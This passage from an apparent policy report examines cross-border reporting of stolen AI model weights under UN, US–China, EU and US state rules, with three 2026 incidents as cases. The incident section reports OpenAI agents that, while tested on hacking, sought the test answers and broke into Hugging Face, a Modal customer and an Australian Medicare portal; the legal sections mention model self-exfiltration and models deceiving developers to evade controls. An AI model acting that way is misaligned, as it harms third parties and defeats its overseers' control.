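Triolo also thinks such a channel could stay useful when relations are tense, though past experience gives some reason for doubt. China suspended several dialogues with the US in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call. The AI dialogue began within the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could also interrupt it. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

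The five questions give these answers for the four arrangements:

| Question | UN directory | US–Russia, 2013 | US–China, 2015 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | The sender's own decision | A cyber incident that worries either government | A request for information or help | A "serious" incident, with no public threshold |
| Who tells whom? | Any listed state tells any other | Response teams, nuclear centres or senior officials | Mainly law-enforcement officials | Not public |
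| How fast? | No deadline; tests ask for a reply in 24 hours | No deadline | "Timely" | "Prompt", with no public deadline |
| What does it contain, and who may see it? | No agreed form; the sender decides | Technical traces or formal questions | Evidence and news of investigations | Not public |
| What can the recipient do? | Search its systems, patch, or act against a server | Search its systems, reply or deny | Investigate and preserve evidence | Depends on what the alert contains |

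### The example breach with an unknown intruder

Suppose that on day 13 the Irish CSIRT receives the address of the thief's server in a third country. If that country has no team in FIRST, the UN directory may be the quickest way to find someone there. The Irish team writes to the technical contact, and Ireland's foreign ministry writes to the diplomatic one. If they answer within the time requested in the ping test, Ireland hears back on day 14. The third country should acknowledge the message and look into it, but no binding rule requires it to do either.

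Ireland could also write to every other contact in the directory. Nigeria and Peru, if they have nominated contacts, would then get the news at the same time as France. They could search for the server address, although they probably have no frontier developer for the intruder to attack next. A description of the model would be more useful to them, but Ireland may not have one because NIS2 doesn't require the developer to include it in its report.

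The US government is more likely to know what the model can do, because the developer called the FBI on day 10. It could alert Beijing through the AI channel if the channel were working by then. But American officials would probably wait, because they would have to explain that someone had stolen a powerful model whose existence they might not have made public, that they didn't know who had it, and that it had harmed nobody so far. They would be even less likely to alert Moscow, because the cyber channel there appears to have closed.

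### When the thief may be among the recipients

Now suppose that by day 20 American analysts suspect the intelligence service of a state listed in the directory, though they are not certain. The server is in that state's territory.

A request to seize the server would then go to the government that may have ordered the theft. That government would learn that investigators had found the server, and it could move the copy and deny everything. The request would still be useful because the UN norm applies to states that *knowingly* allow their territory to be used, and a government that has received a notice can't easily claim ignorance later. This might help the US justify sanctions, but it wouldn't recover the weights.

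The Irish or American officials could instead write to everyone except the suspect, but this offers limited protection when the list of recipients is long. If each of 120 governments independently had a 99% chance of keeping the message from the suspect, all of them would succeed only about 30% of the time. With five recipients, the figure is about 95%. The 99% is invented and may well be too high, because an intelligence service that can steal weights from a frontier developer can probably read the email of some small national CSIRTs.

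Officials therefore need to consider what each part of a notice would reveal. A list of server addresses would show the thief which servers investigators had found. A description of the model would give the thief almost no new information, but it could attract other buyers and spies.

The two parts could therefore go to different recipients. A few trusted teams could receive the traces while investigators are still watching the server. Many more governments could receive a general warning, with advice on what to patch or prepare for but no mention of the server or the suspected thief. The warning would still reveal that someone had detected the theft, but that matters less after a few weeks, because a competent thief would have made other copies by then.

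### Whether anyone would warn a rival

Many officials would find warning a rival naive. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, although he said this before the September agreement. Weeks before that agreement, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation. An American official who proposed telling Beijing about the theft of an even better model would face hard questions at home.

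The exchange would also be lopsided. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so China would have fewer thefts to report, and the US would be admitting to most of the failures.

Both governments, however, have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with a stolen model. Hospitals in Shanghai and Chicago use some of the same software, so one cyberattack could hit both, and a pathogen would spread to both cities. Bessent wanted a common understanding with China on risks including non-state actors and runaway AI agents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

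Rivals have warned each other about terrorists. In December 2017, Putin called Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024, when relations were far worse, the US warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. The US was evidently willing to warn Russia even while arming Ukraine against it.

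Russia had no use for the terrorists' bomb plans except to stop the attack, whereas China or Russia might very much like a copy of a stolen American frontier model. Washington and Beijing would share an interest in stopping the thieves, but if Washington told Beijing which gang had the weights and where, Chinese intelligence might get there first and keep them.

A limited warning therefore seems more plausible than full cooperation. The US could tell China that criminals had a model with strong hacking abilities and recommend urgent patches, without identifying the gang or the server holding the stolen copy. If the server were in China, the US would have to choose between giving China the address and leaving the copy where it was. Sharing it might be reasonable if the gang was about to publish the weights, since China could then get them anyway.

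All of this assumes that Washington knows criminals have the copy. In the example breach, nobody knows who the intruder is on day 10, and the suspects include the governments that would receive the warning. Investigators may need months to rule those governments out, and by then the criminals could already have used the model.

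## AI laws that require developers to report weight theft

A government can't warn allies or rivals about a theft it doesn't know about. It may never hear of one, because a developer in the US may decide not to call the FBI, and one in the EU may fall outside NIS2. Laws written specifically for AI developers could close this gap. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have rules on reporting serious AI incidents that mention model weights. Only the EU rules make the theft itself reportable, while the three state laws require a report on stolen weights only after the theft has caused a death or injury.

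### Five days under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days.

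The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it lists "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came out.

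The Code's glossary, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The developer therefore has to report such access even without proof of copying.

A reluctant developer could argue that the five-day deadline doesn't cover theft by a human intruder, but the argument is weak because the glossary expressly includes unauthorised actors. The deadline applies when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, directly or indirectly. The developer could say that this describes a model that escapes, and that a model whose file is stolen hasn't led to anything.

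The other, more serious objection is that the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. Latham & Watkins list these as death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's glossary says the Act's definitions prevail over other readings of the same terms, so a developer could argue that a theft without such a result isn't a serious incident and never starts the five-day reporting period. The AI Office could answer that signatories explicitly promised to report exfiltration, or that losing exclusive control of an enormously valuable secret is itself serious harm to property. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the separate duty for high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't settle the question.

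The Code asks for more useful information than NIS2 does. The first report gives the dates, any harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. It also includes any actions the company recommends to the authorities, so a developer could suggest warning hospitals or software makers. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and an incident isn't resolved until the company has taken measures against the related systemic risks. A developer that had only removed the intruder from its network would struggle to claim this, so the updates might continue for months while the stolen copy is in circulation.

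The AI Office would also start with some knowledge of a released model, because signatories must send the Office a risk report before releasing a model in the EU. If someone later stole the model, officials could look up what it can do, which a national CSIRT usually can't. The Office would have no such report on an unreleased model.

The Commission published a form in November 2025 to make reporting easier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal, the Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

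Neither Article 78(5) of the Act nor the reporting part of the Code obliges the AI Office to warn another state about the theft. Article 78(5) does let the Commission and member states share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Within the EU, the Commission is already an observer in the CSIRTs network, so it could raise a theft there without any new arrangement.

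### California's injury requirement

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
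- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads the first item the same way. Under that reading, a developer wouldn't have to tell California about the theft of even the most dangerous model if nobody was hurt.

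The second item covers only a narrow range of later misuse. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law counts cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If the thief directed the attack, even $2 billion in damage might not qualify.

Only the fourth item doesn't require harm. California's lawmakers evidently accepted that some events should be reported before anyone gets hurt, but they didn't apply this to theft. That seems inconsistent with the act's own findings, which describe timely reports as essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

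The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside them, even if the stolen model is dangerous.

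*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) states that weight theft also counts as a reportable incident under SB 53 if it leads to property damage. The paper cites section 1107, which is in the bill's chapter on whistleblower protection. That chapter's definition includes "damage to, or loss of, property", but the definition that governs company reports doesn't. If loss of property counted, a developer might have to report almost any theft of weights, because a trade secret is a kind of property and the thief has destroyed its secrecy. As the law stands, the broader wording mainly affects which employees have protection.

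Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents may be the state's best source of early news about a theft. They can tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not punish them for it. A security engineer who thought that managers were hiding a dangerous theft could try to use this protection, although the company might argue that the danger came from the thief's activities and not its own.

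A developer can also bind itself to report weight theft by promising to do so in its safety framework. SB 53 requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for failing to report an incident. California could therefore enforce a promise to notify the government of any weight theft, though a developer worried about enforcement can leave that promise out.

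California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may, but don't have to, pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. They must first consider trade secrets and national security. The law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients, so information from a report would normally reach authorities in Dublin through the US federal government.

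### How New York dropped weight theft from its list

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The version of its RAISE Act that lawmakers first approved covered theft, unauthorised access and accidental release of model weights, according to National Law Review. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that an event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm didn't have to happen. The theft of a model that was good at designing pathogens would probably have been reportable as soon as the developer discovered it.

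Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of the Californian text. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

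According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the final version of New York's law again requires that access to the weights result in death or injury. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline runs from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A slow investigation therefore delays the report, as it does under NIS2.

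Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena write that it defines critical safety incidents exactly as California and New York do, so a theft of weights that has harmed nobody wouldn't trigger its reporting deadline either.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report on weights? | Unauthorised access or transfer | Access or theft that has led to death or bodily injury | As in California |
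| Who receives it? | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if urgent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast? | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk |
| What does it contain? | Events, model, harm, response and advice to authorities | Date, reason for reporting, short description, any link to internal use | As in California |
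| Will another state hear of it? | Possibly, under a confidentiality agreement | Only the federal government is on the list | No known duty to tell one |

According to IRMI's summary, a report under New York's law must contain the same four items as one under California's. Neither law requires a description of what the model can do, and neither does NIS2.

### The example breach in Brussels and Sacramento

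Suppose the US developer in the example breach has signed the Code and sells older models in the EU. On day 10 it finds that an intruder has copied its unreleased model, so its first report to the AI Office is due on day 15. If NIS2 also covered the developer, its fuller notification to the Irish authorities would be due on day 13. The Irish report would be more useful for finding the intruder, while the AI Office report would be more useful for preparing for misuse of the model.

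The Code commits signatories to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that an unreleased model counts. The developer might still argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the stolen model, because the Act regulates models on the EU market and nobody can buy this one. A cautious company would report the theft anyway. A company that sold nothing in the EU would have no duty under the Act, even though the theft took place in Ireland.

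If the report arrives, the AI Office knows which model the intruder took but has no earlier file on it. Officials would have to ask what the model can do, and getting an answer might take several days. They could then alert the member states and, where a confidentiality agreement exists, governments outside the EU. If the theft is still unresolved, the first update is due by day 43.

California requires no report when the developer detects the theft on day 10, because nobody has been hurt. Suppose the thief uses the model to attack a hospital abroad on day 200, and a patient dies. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, so it learns of the death only when investigators trace the attack to its model on day 230. Its report to the Office of Emergency Services is due on day 245, almost eight months after it detected the theft. New York's deadline would fall on day 233 if the developer accepted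 the investigators' finding at once. If the thief had emptied a few thousand bank accounts instead, neither state would require a report.

By then it is too late to hunt for the intruder, and the hospital already knows it has a problem. The developer may have called the FBI on day 10, but the American state laws don't make that more likely.

### The argument for reporting before harm

Gomez and colleagues examined how well reporting rules of this kind work in practice. They started with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI laws and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight. An assessor applies these in order to decide whether an incident needs an international response:

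1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, exfiltration of weights, or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they belong together?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
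6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the assessor escalates the incident immediately, without proof of harm. The assessor can also escalate other incidents or issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering help, and discards the rest. Gomez and colleagues applied these steps to ten incidents, asked what evidence was available at different times, and varied the facts to see when the result changed.

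| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; planting of Russian disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
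| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

None of the ten cases was a theft of weights, so the test provides no direct evidence about how the criteria would handle one. The argument for including weights is therefore a separate one. Gomez and colleagues would not wait for harm to occur if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

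The last condition fits weight theft well. A developer that detects the theft doesn't know what the thief does with the weights, and a hospital that is attacked doesn't know which model helped plan the attack. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) adds that waiting for confirmed harm before reporting may leave it too late to intervene.

Whether severe harm is likely depends on the model. The third criterion has no exception for a model weaker than one anyone can download, so an assessor would escalate the theft of that model too. The Code sensibly exempts weaker models from its security commitments, but it does not exempt them from reporting, where the exemption is needed for this purpose.

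The order of the questions is also a problem. The first is whether AI helped to cause the incident, which it doesn't in an ordinary burglary of a data centre. Applied strictly, the framework would exclude the theft before anyone reached the question about weights. Its creators can't have intended this and could easily fix it, but testing the framework on even one real or invented weight theft would probably have exposed the problem.

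The results also involved a good deal of judgment. The deepfakes and the psychological harm led to escalation even though neither reached "severe" in any single category of harm, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They also say the EU's rules require harm in nearly all cases, but they don't take into account the Code's five-day deadline for reporting exfiltration. Their criticism is correct about California but too harsh on the rules for companies that have signed the Code, unless the narrow reading of "serious incident" prevails.

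The point about incentives is stronger. The companies that can see most AI dangers early have the least reason to report them, which is a good argument for a legal duty. The criteria also leave out the intruder's motive, because investigators can rarely establish it in the first days. A rule that applied only once investigators knew whether a spy or a criminal had the weights would be useless in the example breach.

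### What a better rule might say

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a different trigger for reporting in the US. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate the response, investigate the cause and require other developers to improve their security. Ortega modelled these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which often require reports of events that hurt nobody.

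Ortega's worked example is a phishing attack on an electricity grid, but the trigger also suits weight theft rather well. Suppose that, according to the document, a model could help with cyberattacks but its safeguards prevent this. Theft of the weights invalidates that claim, because the thief can weaken or remove the safeguards. If the document instead shows that the model is too weak to help anyone, the theft changes little and may not need a report. The rule therefore separates dangerous thefts from harmless ones before anyone is harmed.

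The proposal also has weaknesses. A developer could write a vague document with few claims to contradict, which is why Ortega suggests that the government might review it first. The proposal also covers only systems already released to the public, so the model in the example breach would have no such document, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write one for internal use.

Unreleased models are a central concern for Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, they concluded that the three state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. They think companies should have to report model theft even if nobody has suffered harm. They also want agencies to be able to ask follow-up questions, since the current laws require little more than a date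 and a summary.

Requiring earlier reports has drawbacks. Companies would report suspicions that turn out to be unfounded, at a time when their security staff are busiest, and a duty that depends on what a company knows might encourage it to look less closely. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice followed by a full account, with minimum standards for the assessments companies must carry out. For a weight theft, the first notice could give only the time of the transfer, the name of the model and a telephone number.

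They also want governments to pass reports on to people who can use them, including close allies, and they criticise some state laws for limiting the sharing of what companies report about internal use of their models. Sharing reports this way would matter as much as an earlier deadline. Even under the strictest rule, a report about a dangerous model could end up in a state office in Sacramento or Albany whose staff have no authority to contact a foreign government and may not know which part of the federal government should.

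## How three AI security incidents of 2026 were reported across borders

Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how AI companies report security failures. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for other businesses, and reached some model files. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were not weight thefts, so they are evidence only about who notified whom and how long it took.

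### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks, based in San Mateo, California, sells access to open AI models, whose weights anyone can download. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Its customers include Uber, the coding company Cursor, and Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents.

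Most of the dates below come from *Fireworks AI Breach*, in which the security engineer David (2026) compared the public notices of all four companies. The date of the first notice comes from 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* adds details about Notion, and Inc. Russia adds two dates for Cursor.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 6 October |
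|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first intrusion | 0 |
| 7 October | An intruder reads Uber data through Fireworks' access | 1 |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first notice and tells Uber | 3 |
| 24 October | Fireworks suffers a second intrusion and detects it the same day | 18 |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace offers a tampered program for about 11 hours | 23 |
| 30 October | Cursor tells its customers | 24 |
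| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about unauthorised access | 27 |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be affected | 31 |
| 9 November | Fireworks discloses that an intruder reached incomplete models | 34 |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with US state attorneys general | 35 |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account | 38 |

Fireworks told Uber within three days, and Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks the same day. According to David, Uber's own notice dates the access to 7 October and the warning to 9 October. These dates seem more reliable than the one in Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack*, which gives 9 October as the date of the hack.

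Notion heard 24 days later than Uber. UA.News says Fireworks told its partners on the evening of 2 November, but it can't have told all of them then. The gap may have an innocent explanation. Fireworks may not have realised earlier that Notion was affected, or Notion's data may have been exposed only in the second intrusion, in which case the delay was nine days. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

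Cursor's case is the best argument for a quick warning. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Cursor traced the tampered program to access it had given Fireworks, and up to 5,000 users received the program. If the first intrusion exposed that access, a warning on 7 October would have given Cursor three weeks to withdraw it. It isn't clear when Fireworks told Cursor. A warning to all 10,000 customers would have alarmed many that weren't at risk, but changing a few access keys is much less work than cleaning up after a second break-in.

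### Which intrusion reached the weights

Fireworks said in its first notice that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. It then brought in investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Fireworks disclosed on 9 November that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. "Secrets" here are passwords and access keys.

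Some reports connect the weights with the second intrusion instead. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, writes that the second break-in affected billing data and model weights, and Inc. Russia lists weights right after describing the events of 24 October. 杨 lists the affected data for both intrusions together. David, like Bloomberg, connects the weights with the first intrusion.

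The early October date is more likely, since Bloomberg attributes the finding to the investigation of that breach, while the other reports seem to have treated the two intrusions as one. There is no good public evidence that the intruders took weights in the second intrusion, on 24 October, though it may also have reached them. Fireworks said only that the second intrusion affected more customer data, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files.

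The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean part of a finished model's file, which is usually useless alone, or a model saved before its training finished, which can work quite well. 杨 translates it as "unfinished", but a translator has to choose one meaning. The press accounts don't name the models or their owners, and it isn't clear whether the intruder copied the files or only reached them. The incident still counts as a weight breach, because the term includes access that may have led to copying.

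It was probably not a dangerous one, because a thief can just download an open model. Moonshot AI, for example, has published the full weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A customer's adapted version of an open model might be commercially valuable, but it would usually be about as dangerous as the original.

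The intruders don't seem to have been after weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, a business known as LLMjacking. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has seen victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, Greig reports. Such groups need working accounts on someone else's machines, whereas with a stolen weight file they would have to pay to run the model themselves. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the files at Fireworks included a frontier model's weights.

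### How the notices compare with the NIS2 deadlines

It is unclear whether NIS2 applied to Fireworks, but the directive's deadlines are useful for comparison. A company that became aware of an incident on 6 October would have to send an early warning by 7 October, a fuller notification by 9 October and a final report by 9 November, one month after the notification. For an incident discovered on 24 October, the deadlines would be 25 October, 27 October and 27 November.

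Fireworks happened to publish its two notices on 9 October and 9 November. A company that met every NIS2 deadline with the same information would have told the authorities on 9 October that it had no evidence of access to models, and corrected this a month later. The authorities could have asked for an interim report, but they would have had little reason to ask about models after that first answer. They might not have learned about the weights any sooner under the NIS2 deadlines, because the investigation may have needed the time. Fireworks hasn't said publicly when the investigators found the problem.

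The second intrusion compares less well with the NIS2 deadlines. Fireworks took nine days to tell Notion and 16 days to tell the public, far longer than 24 or 72 hours, though less than a month. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the deadlines apply to confidential reports to an authority, not notices to customers or the public. Fireworks also told law enforcement, according to Claims Journal. The public accounts don't give the date, so it may have done so within hours.

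Notion's experience was similar to the public's. According to UA.News, the incident seemed on 2 November to involve only synthetic (invented) test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be affected, and by 8 November there was a confirmed list of affected data, which included transcripts of users' conversations with Notion's AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that less than 1% of workspaces were affected. That is still more than Notion would have expected from the first message.

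Both corrections made the incident look worse. This is common early in an investigation, when "no evidence" often means that the search is unfinished. A government that receives a first notice about a weight breach should therefore treat any reassurance in it as provisional, and the sender should plan to send updates.

### Driver's licences and model files

The same break-in led to very different treatment of personal data and weights. Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers, according to Inc. Russia, and told the attorneys general of several US states. Engadget gives the number of people whose licences the intruders exposed in some of these states: 3,430 from South Carolina, 2,567 from Massachusetts and 1,873 from Rhode Island. Nobody has published a comparable list of models.

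American states require companies to report stolen personal data, and a company can comply by looking up where the affected people live. Uber filed its reports 32 days after Fireworks' warning, which isn't fast, but an official in Rhode Island now knows fairly precisely how the theft affects the state. The potential victims of a stolen model can't be looked up this way, so a law on notifying states about stolen weights would need another way to determine which states to notify.

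No government is publicly known to have told another about the Fireworks incident. There was some reason to, because Google found that the groups behind LLMjacking work from several parts of the world, and Mandiant had handled cases in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. A national CSIRT could have used the traces to look for the same criminals in its own country.

Private companies did some of this work instead. Google published a general warning about LLMjacking on 2 November, a week before Fireworks' second notice, and CSIRTs anywhere could read it. Cursor had the attacker's server taken down, according to Network Security Magazine. That is a useful precedent for model theft, where somebody needs to act quickly against the receiving server. But shutting down a server may destroy evidence of where a copy went next, so investigators would usually want to secure its contents first.

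### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. It reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. The disclosure is roughly what a good first notice looks like, since readers could tell which questions were still open.

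Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills internally, and the models had searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders. It also said its security team had noticed the unusual activity on its own, but that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact.

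In a technical report the following month, OpenAI said that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It therefore went public about a day after that discovery. That is very quick, although Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

The first public accounts left out a victim. On 27 July Hugging Face reported that the agents had also entered a testing environment hosted by another company. The next day Akshat Bubna of Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the intrusion had affected one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The customer may have heard privately before then, but the public learned of it a week after OpenAI's statement.

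It is harder to establish which authorities heard about the incident, and when. Axios reports that OpenAI was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model at the time, so it was already in contact with officials, who would not have liked to learn about the break-in from the news. OpenAI therefore probably told them early, but this doesn't prove that it did. As Arnold and Llerena concluded, the state AI laws arguably didn't require a report.

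The five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is a better fit because it covers breaches that a signatory's model led to. Counting from 20 July, a report to the AI Office would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI published a blog post well before then, but that isn't a report to the AI Office, and officials would have needed more detail than it contained.

No government is publicly known to have notified another in this case either. France would have been an obvious recipient, since Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris. After 21 July, a formal notice would have been useful only if it contained something the companies hadn't published, such as technical traces or the names of other victims.

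In this case, the company that controlled the intruder came forward and could stop its agents. A thief who has copied a model's weights has no reason to come forward or stop, so governments might wait months for the information that OpenAI provided in five days.

### Twelve weeks to a notice about Medicare

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

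Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access. Discovery took 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it happened, and the report took another 10 to 40. Even 10 days is far longer than the 72-hour NIS2 yardstick. But a stricter deadline could have shortened the twelve-week delay by at most about five and a half weeks, so better monitoring of the agents would probably have helped Australia more.

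OpenAI, an American company, reported directly to the Australian government, so no notice between states was needed. There is no public sign that the US government warned Australia first, although both countries belong to the Five Eyes. The US government may have had nothing to pass on if OpenAI hadn't told it about the incident.

Reporting directly made sense because the portal had an obvious owner, which could check its own records. A developer whose weights were stolen would have no particular reason to contact Australia.

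### What the missing government notices mean

None of the three cases produced a publicly known warning from one government to another, but governments may still have exchanged some. The allies investigating Salt Typhoon cooperated privately for months before they published their findings.

There was also less for governments to do than in a serious weight breach. The companies could warn Fireworks' customers, the Hugging Face incident was public, and OpenAI knew whom to contact about Medicare. So the cases can't show whether governments would share news of a stolen model if no company had already done so. They are better evidence about how companies behave, but three incidents are very few, especially as two involve the same company.

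The three incidents are also unlikely to be typical, because they leave out companies that kept quiet or never noticed an intruder, so delays across all incidents are probably longer than in these three.

### The example breach on the same timetables

In the example breach, the developer finds the theft on day 10. If it follows the Fireworks timetable, it publishes a first notice on day 13, perhaps saying that it has no evidence of access to models, and mentions the weights on day 44. It might mention them sooner, because it has a record of a one-terabyte transfer from the start, whereas Fireworks had to reconstruct what the intruder had reached.

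A developer that moved as fast as OpenAI did in July would publish on day 11. Governments in Lagos and Lima would then get the news at the same time as those in London and Paris, but the thief would see it too. On the Medicare timetable, a notice would go out between day 20 and day 50.

The slower timetables seem more realistic for a theft like this. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in within a day of identifying its agents, but Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI took at least ten days in the Medicare case, where the victim had made no announcement. In the example breach, only the developer knows about the theft, so nobody else is likely to announce it first.

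## Nuclear and health notification compared with the cyber channels

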